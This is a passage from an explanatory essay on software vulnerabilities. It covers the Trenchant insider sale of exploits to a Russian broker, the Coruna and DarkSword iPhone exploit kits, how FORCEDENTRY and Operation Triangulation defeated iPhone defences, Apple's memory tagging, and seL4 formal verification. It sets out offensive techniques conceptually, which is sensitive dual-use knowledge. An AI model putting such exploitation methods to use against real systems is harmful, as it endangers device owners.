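Official efforts have so far concentrated on this backlog. By early September the White House had created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by advanced AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Five weeks after Healey and Daniel's article, Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said that the platform was being prepared for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI to sort them. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and that agencies should concentrate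 on systems exposed to the internet and on flaws that attackers already exploit. He did not address which flaws the NSA should keep. Following his advice would leave many disclosed flaws unpatched for a long time, and a spy agency could keep using them as n-days without asking the board.

Gold Eagle, like the NSA's own collection, is at risk of theft. FDD (2026), a Washington think-tank, warned that the platform will become a high-value target because it gathers sensitive flaws from AI developers, security firms and government agencies. A thief who got in would have a list of flaws that many organisations had not yet fixed.

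## The theft from Trenchant and the trade in exploits

Governments buy many of their exploits, and each supplier must protect its own store of secret flaws. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, a senior employee of the American contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. His prosecution revealed prices and payment terms that buyers and sellers normally keep secret.

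### Contractors and brokers

A researcher who finds a flaw can sell it to someone who wants to use it or report it to the maker, who may pay a reward. Some researchers work for contractors, and others work alone and sell to brokers.

Trenchant is a contractor owned by the American defence company L3Harris, which formed it from Azimuth and Linchpin Labs, two Australian firms L3Harris bought in 2018. Trenchant sells exploits and other hacking tools only to the American government and its allies, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. Williams's buyer, Operation Zero, is a broker in St Petersburg that claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the US Treasury accuses the broker of offering rewards for exploits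 against American software.

Agencies with their own hackers still have reasons to leave part of the market to contractors. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) explains that the NSA wants exploits it can use covertly for a long time, so it won't lend them to an agency that might expose them in a short operation. The FBI wants evidence for a particular case and may have to defend its methods in court. Many smaller agencies could use exploits but can't afford a research team. A contractor can supply all of these customers.

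### Payment by instalment

Someone buying an exploit can't be sure it works until he has tested it, and the software's maker might patch the flaw a week after he pays. Williams's contracts with Operation Zero dealt with both risks. The broker generally owed him an initial payment once it had confirmed that the code worked, and more if the code kept working. Under a $500,000 contract from June 2025, he was to receive $300,000 at first and then two payments of $100,000, the last in September. Sellers can also charge for repairing an exploit after the maker changes the software. Williams once agreed to provide at least three months of such support at $10,000 a month.

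The instalments do little to protect the buyer against an outsider finding the flaw. If flaws last 6.9 years on average, as RAND estimated, about 3.5% become public within 90 days. Holding back $200,000 for 90 days would therefore save the buyer about

0.035 × $200,000 = $7,000

on average. An exploit can fail more often than that, because a routine update may break it while the flaw stays secret. But the instalments probably matter more as a way to keep the seller honest. He still has a copy of the exploit, which he could sell again or report to the maker for a reward. If he does either and the exploit stops working, he loses the remaining payments.

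A second sale worries the buyer because every user may expose the exploit. Suppose each user has a 10% chance of exposing it in a year, independently of the others. The exploit then has a 90% chance of surviving the year with one user, but only about 66% (0.9⁴) with four. An exclusive exploit is therefore worth more to a buyer, but he has no reliable way to check that it is exclusive. Sellers may not know who ends up with an exploit either. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, which suggests that the Russians were reselling it, and he later sold them at least one more tool.

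### What the prices show

| Contract | Agreed price | What is known of the terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first, after Williams approached the broker in April 2022 | About $240,000 | More money once the exploit passed a test, and for updates |
| 4 December 2023 | $2 million | Consistent with a reward the broker had advertised that September |
| June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 up front and $200,000 later |

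The $2 million contract suggests that Operation Zero's advertised rewards are at least sometimes real offers. Sellers may still receive much less than the agreed price. Williams's contracts totaled more than $4 million, and the documented upfront payments totaled more than $1.3 million, although according to Zero Day, he may have collected more.

These prices don't show which products are harder to attack, because the public court records don't identify the products. The most expensive tool cost about eight times as much as the cheapest. It may have attacked a better-protected product, or it may have performed more of the steps in an exploit chain.

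It is also hard to tell whether prices have risen. Healey's more detailed estimate assumed that the NSA paid between $250,000 and $1 million per flaw in 2013, and Williams's contracts range from just under $250,000 to $2 million. But Williams was selling components of unknown quality to a buyer that many Western researchers would refuse to deal with. He also hadn't paid to develop them, so he could profit at almost any price.

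### How Williams took the code

Williams, an Australian, once worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA. By 2016 he had joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. He approached Operation Zero under the name John Taylor, and it is unclear whether the broker knew who he was or where the exploits came from.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network. Williams could carry the code out himself, whereas the attackers at Natanz had to wait for somebody to carry their worm in. He copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney and moved it to a personal computer. He then removed anything that pointed to him or his employer and sent the code to the broker in encrypted form.

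In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, Trenchant learned that a broker outside the United States was selling part of a Trenchant product. The company opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee the person running it. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. It identified only one breach, by a former employee who had used an air-gapped device to go on the internet.

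The following February, Williams told another employee by video call that he was suspended on suspicion of having a second job. Trenchant later fired the man, who told TechCrunch he had learned from a colleague that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied it, saying he worked on iPhone flaws and had no access to the Chrome ones, and called himself a scapegoat. Williams may have deliberately shifted suspicion onto him, but the court documents don't address this, and it isn't known whether Williams sold any Chrome exploits.

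Williams knew that the FBI was running its own investigation when he signed the $500,000 contract in June 2025 and sent the code, days before meeting its agents. In a July interview, he told them that the thief had most likely downloaded the code from the secure network onto something like an external drive, which was how he had taken it himself. He confessed in August when agents confronted him with their evidence.

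He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on 29 October 2025. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. (Some of his 22 watches were fakes.)

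Williams admitted that he had cost Trenchant $35 million, about 27 times the payments prosecutors documented. The basis for that figure is unclear. Zero Day reports that he gave the FBI the same estimate for at least two of the tools, and that his lawyer objected to receiving only a summary of the losses the day before sentencing. A loss so much larger than the payments is plausible in principle, because a contractor can sell one tool to several agencies and charge for its upkeep, but those customers may stop trusting the tool once a Russian broker has a copy. The court heard the intelligence agencies' account of the damage in private.

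The theft also exposed everyone who used the products those tools targeted to attack. If American agencies bought the tools under non-disclosure agreements, the review board may never have considered the flaws they exploited.

### An iPhone kit with three known users

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described an iPhone exploit kit that had spread well beyond its first users. The kit's developers apparently called it Coruna. It contains 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains, for iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. An attack only required the phone's owner to visit a website that contained the code. A script identified the phone's model and iOS version, then fetched the right exploits.

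| When Google saw Coruna | Who was using it | Whom they attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | A small number of chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China | Any iPhone user who visited its fake financial websites |

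As Coruna moved between these users, its exploits stayed the same but were put to a different purpose. The criminals' version installed a program that searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and stole from cryptocurrency wallets. The program's log messages were in Chinese, but the comments in the exploits were in native English. The criminals or a supplier had evidently attached a new program to somebody else's exploits.

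Everything Google saw in 2025 happened after Apple had fixed the main flaws. The first browser flaw that Google recovered had been a zero-day, but Apple patched it in January 2024. By the time the criminals used Coruna, its exploits worked only on phones whose owners were about two years behind on updates. The CyberWire, citing CyberScoop, reports that Coruna still compromised at least 42,000 devices.

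Coruna also gives an idea of how much a single attack on an iPhone requires. Google sorts the exploits by the kind of protection they defeat. One kind takes over the browser's memory, another gets past a check on the addresses the processor uses, and another escapes the browser's sandbox. The attacker then needs higher privileges and a way around the protection of the phone's memory tables. If a chain needs one exploit of each of these five kinds, and each costs between $240,000 and $2 million, as in Williams's contracts, the chain would cost

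5 × $240,000 = $1.2 million to 5 × $2 million = $10 million.

This is only a rough guide, since nobody knows whether his tools were comparable. But it agrees with an estimate by Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify, that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop. The criminals probably paid far less, because Apple had already made the kit useless against newer phones and they could not otherwise have expected to profit from it.

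### Where Coruna came from

Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also exploited as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky disclosed in 2023 and whose targets included dozens of the company's employees. The shared flaws prove little about who wrote Coruna's exploits, because the details had long been public and other researchers had written exploits for both flaws without seeing the original code. Kaspersky therefore at first considered the public evidence too weak to link Coruna's code to Triangulation.

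Kaspersky changed its position after analysing Coruna itself. On 26 March, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in Coruna and Triangulation. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits is an updated version of one from Triangulation. The other four use the same framework, and the developers wrote two of them after Triangulation became public.

Kaspersky's *Coruna* supports this conclusion by pointing to unnecessary checks in the old exploit. That exploit stopped working when Apple released a test version of iOS 16.5, yet it checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors released in late 2023. The newer exploits need these checks, and the developers apparently build all five exploits from the same source code, so the old one includes them too. Whoever maintained the code was therefore still working on it around the end of 2023.

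That is good evidence of common authorship, but it doesn't establish a nationality. Russian officials blamed the NSA for Triangulation, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). iVerify, which found Coruna independently, wrote that it was "likely built by a nation-state". Cole told Wired that Coruna was "very likely" American because it resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government.

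The most direct claim comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss them. Their account fits the English comments and Cole's reading of the code, so Trenchant probably wrote at least some of Coruna, though no official document released so far confirms it.

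Schneier goes further and suggests that a Trenchant employee sold the kit to the Russian government. The dates are consistent with this, since Williams was selling tools throughout the period when somebody was updating Coruna, and a suspected Russian group later used it. But Williams admitted to stealing eight components, and Coruna contains 23 exploits. One component could hold several exploits, or he could have supplied only some of them. Coruna's first known user was a surveillance vendor's customer rather than a Russian agency, although Google may not have spotted the users in the order they obtained the kit. Google says it is "unclear" how the kit spread and infers only that there is an active second-hand market for zero-day exploits.

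It seems unlikely that someone rebuilt Coruna from recorded network traffic, the way Buckeye seems to have rebuilt an NSA exploit. The Chinese criminals accidentally put a debug version of Coruna online, which is a version for developers, and it left the exploits readable and included their internal code names. A recording of an attack would not normally contain this material. Somebody with access to the developers' files probably passed them on, though it need not have been Williams.

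### DarkSword

Coruna was already old when Google found it, but a second kit, DarkSword, attacked much newer iPhones and included flaws that were still zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a chain of six vulnerabilities that worked on iOS 18.4 through 18.7. Apple released iOS 18.7 in September 2025, and Google saw the first attacks that November.

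The group UNC6748 used DarkSword against people in Saudi Arabia through a website imitating Snapchat. The same month, Google saw it in Turkey in activity linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, and in January 2026 another customer of that company used it in Malaysia. By December, UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was putting DarkSword on Ukrainian websites. These users installed three different spying programs on the phones they broke into.

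Differences between the copies suggest how DarkSword spread. UNC6748's loader, the script that selects an exploit, sometimes selected the wrong one. An update the group installed in November did not account for iOS 18.7, released two months earlier, so Google thinks somebody may have written the update months before the group got or used it. PARS Defense's loader selected the right exploits and encrypted them in transit to the phone. UNC6353 attacked later than either, but Google never saw its copy support iOS 18.7. The group may have received an older version and no updates, which would fit a trade where sellers charge extra for support.

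Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by iOS 26.3. Having several users at once may have shortened the time DarkSword worked, because each campaign gave defenders another chance to capture it. For a time, however, even fully updated phones in those countries were vulnerable.

### Attempts to limit the trade

On the day of Williams's sentencing, the Treasury and State departments sanctioned Operation Zero's network. The targets included Sergey Zelenyuk and his company Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero. The Treasury also listed five associated people and firms, including Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang, and a company in the United Arab Emirates that it says Zelenyuk controls. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions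 Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026).

The sanctions were the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. That law covers significant thefts of Americans' trade secrets, and Williams's conviction also rested on theft. Neither that law nor the charge against Williams would fit a researcher who found a flaw himself and sold it to a foreign broker. However, the sanctions make it illegal for Americans to do business with Operation Zero even if nobody stole the exploit.

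Sanctions will deter researchers who sell under their own names and want to keep ordinary bank accounts. They are less likely to deter someone like Williams, who already risked prison for theft, used a false name and took payment in cryptocurrency. He then converted it through a service that didn't require an account and generally didn't identify its customers. The broker can also buy through companies the Treasury hasn't listed.

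Export controls, which require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad, have a similar weakness. A licensing office can refuse an open sale to an abusive government, but it can't block a sale by someone like Williams, who would not have applied for a licence. A lawyer from the Justice Department's export-control section worked on his case, but he pleaded guilty only to two counts of theft.

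The Pall Mall Process is an international effort to agree on how to limit the harm done by the spyware industry. Google takes part and says it is working with others on norms for using these tools. Such norms could influence governments that buy from surveillance vendors, and the vendors that want their business. They have little influence over a Russian broker that advertises its non-NATO clientele, or over criminals with a second-hand kit. They would be most useful earlier in the supply chain, if governments refused to buy from vendors whose customers misuse exploits or lose control of them.

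After the Williams case, some activists questioned whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren thinks governments need these companies and expects stricter checks on their staff instead. He is right that moving the work inside government would not end leaks, since the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's own tools. But each additional company gives more people access to secret exploits, and background checks might not have stopped Williams, a former intelligence officer. Trenchant needed controls that applied to its managers too, including a second person's approval before anyone copied code off the secure network and an outside investigator once it learned of the leak.

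Restricting foreign purchases also doesn't stop other states from obtaining flaws from their own researchers. In October 2025 Russian lawmakers were discussing a bill that would require researchers to report every vulnerability to the state, much as Chinese companies already must report flaws in their own products. If the bill passed, the Russian government could obtain some flaws without paying a broker.

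## Operation Triangulation and Pegasus against the iPhone

Apple designs the iPhone's processor, writes its operating system and approves most of its apps, so it can strengthen almost every part of the phone's defences. It also has more money to spend on security than nearly any other company. Attackers have still broken into fully updated iPhones for years, sometimes with a message that the owner never opened. Researchers at Google and Kaspersky analysed two of these attacks, FORCEDENTRY and Operation Triangulation, and worked out which defence failed at each step.

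### The layers of an iPhone

An attacker who knows only a target's phone number has to get past several layers before he controls the phone.

| Layer | What it does | What the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message filtering | BlastDoor, a tightly sandboxed process, unpacks incoming iMessages | A flaw in code that BlastDoor runs, or a way around BlastDoor |
| Memory protections | Random addresses and signed pointers make memory errors hard to exploit | A way to learn the addresses and avoid the signatures |
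| Code signing | The phone runs only programs with a signature that Apple accepts | A way to do the work with code already on the phone |
| App isolation | Each app, and many system services, run in a sandbox | A flaw in the kernel or in a service outside the sandbox |
| Kernel protection | The processor guards the most sensitive kernel memory, even from the kernel | A way around the hardware |

iPhones introduced since 2018 attach a cryptographic signature to many of the addresses that an attacker would want to overwrite, like the one in the photo viewer, and check the signature before using the address. Apple calls this pointer authentication. An attacker who writes an address without a valid signature only crashes the program.

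### FORCEDENTRY

NSO Group, an Israeli surveillance vendor, sells governments spyware called Pegasus. In 2016 its customers were still sending targets text messages with links, and the attack worked only if the target tapped one. By 2021 NSO was selling zero-click attacks, which require nothing from the victim. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured one used against a Saudi activist. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, analysed how it broke into the phone.

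The attackers got in through an iMessage feature that made GIF animations loop forever. Before displaying a GIF, iMessage made a copy altered to loop, and it did this outside the BlastDoor sandbox. The copying routine decoded the whole image and identified its format from the file's contents, not its name. Any file whose name ended in ".gif" could therefore reach the decoders for more than 20 image formats, which together probably contained hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

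NSO sent a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s that office scanners used to compress black-and-white pages. The decoder added up the number of symbols in the image using a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. NSO's image pushed the total past that limit, so the decoder reserved space for a few symbols and then wrote many more.

That gave the attackers a memory error, but they still didn't know the randomized memory addresses. An attacker in a web browser can run a script to search for them, but an image decoder doesn't run scripts. JBIG2 does, however, let an image combine areas of pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR, which are enough to build any digital circuit. NSO's file contained more than 70,000 of these commands. While the phone decoded that single image, they formed a small computer that searched memory and did arithmetic.

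In a second analysis, Beer and Groß (2022) explained that the escape from the sandbox needed no memory error. Apple's software has a small language for filtering lists, which a program can use to find, say, all names beginning with "t". In 2007 Apple extended it so that a filter could call almost any function in the system. NSO's code sent a filter to the more privileged process that handles the mobile network. A safeguard stopped programs from running filters they had received from elsewhere, but one type of object switched it off without checking what the filter contained.

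Pointer authentication couldn't stop this stage because the attackers forged no pointers. Code signing couldn't stop it either, since the filter called only functions that Apple had signed. The escape didn't depend on a particular version of iOS. Beer and Groß couldn't follow the attack any further because the next part came from NSO's server.

Apple fixed the decoder in September 2021. It also moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor and, in iOS 15.1, restricted what filters could do.

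### Operation Triangulation

Operation Triangulation ran for about four years, according to Candid.Technology. Kaspersky discovered it while monitoring traffic on the company Wi-Fi network that its employees used for their phones, as Paganini (2023), in *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*, recounts. Few organisations could have made that discovery. Isolation keeps a security app from inspecting the rest of an iPhone just as it keeps out a malicious one, so the clues had to come from outside the phone. (This may be changing. Calif, a small security company, noted in September 2026 that a test version of iOS 27.2 included Endpoint Security, Apple's framework for security software.)

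Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) called Operation Triangulation the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen. It used four zero-days and worked on iOS versions up to 16.2.

| Zero-day | What it gave the attackers |
| --- | --- |
| An instruction in Apple's font software | Control of the process that handled an iMessage attachment |
| An integer overflow in the kernel | Access to all of the phone's physical memory |
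| An undocumented hardware feature | A way past the processor's protection of kernel memory |
| A flaw in the Safari browser | A second way in, through a web page |

The first three vulnerabilities gave the attackers full control of the phone, but they didn't install their spyware yet. They deleted the traces of the attack and opened an invisible Safari window on a page that checked whether the phone belonged to the right person. The page delivered the Safari exploit only after this check. A second kernel exploit followed, which used the same kernel flaw and hardware feature as the first but had mostly different code.

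The hardware feature was present in processors that Apple introduced between 2018 and 2022. Software could write data, a destination and a check value to certain registers, and the chip would put the data at that destination despite the kernel protection. None of Apple's software used these registers, and Larin found no mention of them in the firmware, the published source code or Apple's own descriptions of its devices. He inferred from neighbouring addresses that the registers belonged to the graphics processor, and confirmed it when accessing them made that processor crash.

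Nobody has explained how the attackers knew about the feature. Its secrecy, and a check value that looked like a secret hash, led some readers to suspect a planted back door. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the hash as an error-correcting code, the kind that memory uses to detect faulty bits. The feature is therefore more likely to be a forgotten tool for testing the processor's cache than a back door. Larin and colleagues concede that the attackers could have found it by experiment, but the attackers would have had to guess its purpose, where all its registers were and the order in which to use them. An accidental leak or inside knowledge would be a simpler explanation.

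Apple couldn't change chips it had already sold, so it blocked access to the registers in software by adding them to a list of addresses that the kernel checks before it lets a program use physical memory. Apple had also "silently" removed the font instruction from iOS 16.3 in January 2023, according to iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*. That removed the attack's entry point on updated phones about five months before Kaspersky announced the attack. Phones still on iOS 15 didn't get this fix until July.

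### The causes they share

Both attacks began by exploiting old code. JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s and the font instruction from the early 1990s. Phones keep such code so that they can open old documents. This is useful for PDFs, but the benefit is less clear for an undocumented font instruction that only Apple's software supported.

Strangers could also reach this old code, because anyone can send an iMessage to a phone number, and the phone starts decoding the contents before the owner opens the message. The programmers who wrote the decoders probably never expected this, because people used to open such files deliberately, from senders they knew.

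Once inside, the attackers exploited the exceptions that each layer of protection makes. Sandboxed programs have to ask other processes for services, so there is always some way to communicate across the boundary, and NSO escaped through one of these connections. Triangulation's early stages also used the filtering language, as did the sandbox escape in a Safari attack that Google and Amnesty International discovered in April 2023. Beer (2023) notes that Apple had recently hardened that sandbox by cutting the browser off from the graphics hardware. Apple's 2021 restrictions on the filtering language had evidently not been enough, and *Apple's Predicament* (2023), a Black Hat USA talk, presented a way to circumvent them completely in iOS 16.

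### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker needs one exploit for each of five layers, and has a 20% chance of holding a working exploit for any given layer. If these chances are independent, he can break into the phone with a probability of

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,100. Now suppose that a single flaw gets him past three of the five layers. He needs only three exploits, so his chance rises to

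0.2³ = 0.008,

or 1 in 125. Three of the layers now protect the phone no better than one would.

Layers do much less against an attacker who is good at breaking all of them. If he has an 80% chance of breaking each layer, he gets through all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Having five layers instead of one makes the weak attacker 625 times less likely to succeed, but the strong attacker only about 2.4 times less likely.

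The attacker's work also adds up across layers instead of multiplying, because he can buy an iPhone and develop each exploit separately. A lock with five dials has 100,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 50 tries. Layers multiply the attacker's work only if he has to defeat them all at once and can't tell which one stopped him.

A long chain is harder to keep working, though. If each zero-day has a constant risk of disclosure and lasts 6.9 years on average, as in RAND's study, then four independent ones last on average

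6.9 / 4 ≈ 1.7 years

before the first becomes public. Triangulation ran for more than twice that long, so its operators had probably replaced parts of it. They certainly kept it up to date, because the version that Kaspersky captured supported a processor from 2022.

The hardware feature is a good example of a shared flaw. The kernel protection was supposed to contain an attacker who had already taken over the kernel, but the protection and the kernel depended on the same chip. The attackers' two kernel exploits also shared a weakness, because both relied on the same two flaws and Apple could disable both exploits by fixing either flaw.

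### BlastDoor and Lockdown Mode

FORCEDENTRY avoided BlastDoor, which already existed, because iOS decoded GIFs outside it. After Apple moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor, NSO had to attack BlastDoor itself. In September 2023, Citizen Lab caught the resulting exploit, BLASTPASS, on the fully updated iPhone of an employee of a civil-society organisation in Washington. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) describes another disguised image, this time in WebP format, inside a file for Apple's Wallet app.

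BLASTPASS needed more parts than FORCEDENTRY. FORCEDENTRY worked out the random addresses while the phone was decoding its image, but BLASTPASS already contained the correct addresses when it arrived. Beer thinks the attackers had obtained them with a separate exploit against HomeKit, Apple's software for household devices. This would have worked because BlastDoor apparently used the same random memory layout as other processes, so a leak from one of them also revealed BlastDoor's addresses. Giving BlastDoor its own layout might prevent this. The attackers got around pointer authentication by swapping pointers that Apple had left unsigned.

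NSO also took more care to keep the rest of the chain secret. It encrypted the next stage, which probably contained the escape from BlastDoor, and sent the key in a later iMessage. Beer had the encrypted code but never found a message with the key. Encrypting the stage would also make it harder for another state to copy the exploit from a target's phone, as Buckeye seems to have copied the NSA's from network traffic.

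BlastDoor made NSO's attacks harder, but it didn't keep the company out for long. Some of the techniques in BLASTPASS resemble those that Citizen Lab found on phones attacked in 2022, the year after Apple moved GIFs into BlastDoor. Beer argues that isolation makes an exploit chain longer without necessarily reducing the amount of code a stranger can reach. BlastDoor also tried to display the malicious Wallet file, even though iOS rejected the file as malformed when Beer tried to open it in an ordinary app.

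Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Apple added in 2022, reduces the amount of code an attacker can reach. It blocks most kinds of message attachment and turns off some browser features. Citizen Lab wrote that Apple had confirmed Lockdown Mode would block BLASTPASS. But the setting protects only people who expect an attack and can do without the features it disables.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

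In September 2025, after five years of work, Apple announced that the iPhone 17 and its processor had a built-in defence against memory errors. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes two main parts. The software that allocates memory keeps different types of data on separate pages, so an error in one type can't easily damage another. Within a type, the processor gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and a program can use that memory only if it supplies the same tag.

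In the photo viewer, the caption's memory might have tag 5 and the memory next to it tag 9. An overlong caption would overflow into the memory tagged 9, and the phone would stop the program before the write took effect. The phone also changes the tag whenever it reuses a piece of memory, so an old pointer no longer works. These checks cover the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

A tag can have only 16 values, so a blind guess is right about 6% of the time. Three independent guesses all succeed about once in 4,096 attempts, and each wrong guess crashes a program and leaves a record. But an attacker who can read the tags doesn't have to guess. Researchers had already read tags on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting differences in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. Apple says it designed its own processor so that tags can't leak this way.

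Apple's offensive research team tried to rebuild six real exploit chains to work against the new protection and failed with all six, even after replacing the blocked flaws with new ones. The failure of these replacements is the most important part of the result, because attackers can usually swap one memory error for another when a maker patches it. However, Apple was testing its own product, and the test doesn't show whether the protection would stop attacks like the second half of FORCEDENTRY, which involved no memory error. Beer and Groß predicted in 2022 that memory tagging would push attackers towards flaws of that kind.

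### What attackers and researchers have broken since

In May 2026, Calif announced the first public kernel exploit to work despite Memory Integrity Enforcement. It ran on a Mac with Apple's M5 processor and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The company found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Calif, the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to familiar types, but getting past the new protection also took human experts.

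This is a smaller achievement than breaking into an iPhone remotely. The exploit started from a program already running on the Mac, and the flaws were in software for connecting to file servers. But a small team got past the protection in less than a week, and it had taken Apple five years to build. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* compares the protection to a mesh of overlapping filters that blocks many types of flaw but lets a few through. Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6.

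There is no public proof yet that anyone has used a comparable exploit against a real target. In late September 2026 Apple patched a zero-day in CoreGraphics, the graphics library that NSO attacked in 2021. Help Net Security's *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in “extremely sophisticated” attack (CVE-2026-86950)* (2026) reports that attackers may have used it against specific people running versions before iOS 27, and that Meta had told Apple about it. Calif describes a possible zero-click route through WhatsApp. Apple hasn't revealed which phones the victims had, so it's unclear whether the attackers got past the memory tags, which models older than the iPhone 17 don't have.

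TechRadar's *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* reports that the CoreGraphics flaw was only the second exploited zero-day Apple had patched that year. The number may be low because attacks have become too expensive for many buyers, or because fewer of them come to light. Pegasus is still in use, however. Cybernews' *Apple patches zero-day exploit possibly used in “extremely sophisticated” attacks* cites the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian civil-society group, which found that attackers had used a zero-click exploit to target at least 14 people in Serbia with the spyware since the beginning of 2026.

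When Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, it wrote that there had never been a successful, widespread malware attack on the iPhone. That claim is hard to maintain now that criminals have used the Coruna kit on ordinary people. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) describes a security report from November in which criminals were behind most of the detected attacks using this class of spyware.

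## seL4 and the attempt to prove a kernel free of flaws

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that its code does what its specification says and nothing else. Apple built the iPhone's layers to contain attacks on flawed code, whereas seL4's developers wanted a kernel with no flaws to attack. Their method is formal verification, in which people write a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification and a computer checks every step.

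### Proving a ten-line function

The photo viewer from the first section needs a function that copies a caption into the 200 characters reserved for it. This version, in C, checks the caption's length first. It returns 1 if it copies the caption and 0 if it does not.

```c
int copy_caption(char *dst, const char *src, int len)
{
    int i;
    if (len > 200)
        return 0;
    for (i = 0; i < len; i++) {
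        dst[i] = src[i];
    }
    return 1;
}
```

A tester would try captions of 20, 200 and 5,000 characters, and the function would handle all of them correctly. Testing can reveal flaws but can't establish that none are left, because nobody can try every caption. There are 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, different captions of just eight characters, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

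A proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the function must do:

- If len is between 0 and 200, the function copies the first len characters and returns 1.
- For any other len, it copies nothing and returns 0.
- It changes no other memory.

The specification also lists what the rest of the program must guarantee, for example that dst has room for 200 characters. Every part of the viewer that calls the function then needs its own proof that it meets these conditions.

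The loop is the difficult part, so the person writing the proof looks for an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that the function has copied the first i characters and changed nothing else. This is true before the first pass, when i is 0. Each pass copies one more character and raises i by one, so the invariant stays true. When the loop ends, i equals len, so the function has copied the whole caption. The argument covers every possible caption, and nobody has to run the program.

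But this proof fails, because i equals len at the end only if len isn't negative. If len is −5, the loop never runs, and the function returns 1 when the specification requires 0. Ordinary photos don't have captions of negative length, so they would never reveal the mistake, but an attacker can write any number into the file. Changing the check to "len < 0 || len > 200" fixes the function and completes the proof.

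The specification is more abstract than the code and doesn't mention a loop or a counter. A refinement proof shows that the code can do only what such a specification allows. After that, anyone who proves that the specification never lets a caption overwrite other memory doesn't need a separate proof for the code.

Even the corrected function can go wrong if something it depends on fails. The compiler might translate it incorrectly, or a flaw in the kernel might let another program overwrite the caption. A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The kernel is part of the trusted computing base of every program that runs on it, so it is a sensible place to start proving software correct.

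### The kernel and its proofs

seL4 is a microkernel. It runs programs, divides memory between them and passes their messages, and it leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs outside the kernel. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed its first proof in 2009, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, published by the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

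*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the work. The team linked three descriptions of the kernel by refinement: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, a more detailed specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code. Most of the effort in linking the first two went into invariants, because the parts of a kernel depend on each other and every operation has to preserve every invariant.

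| Proof | What it establishes | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows | 20.5 person-years, 9 of them on tools |
| Integrity | A program can't change data without permission | 7.4 person-months |
| Confidentiality | A program can't learn another's data without permission | 40.7 person-months |
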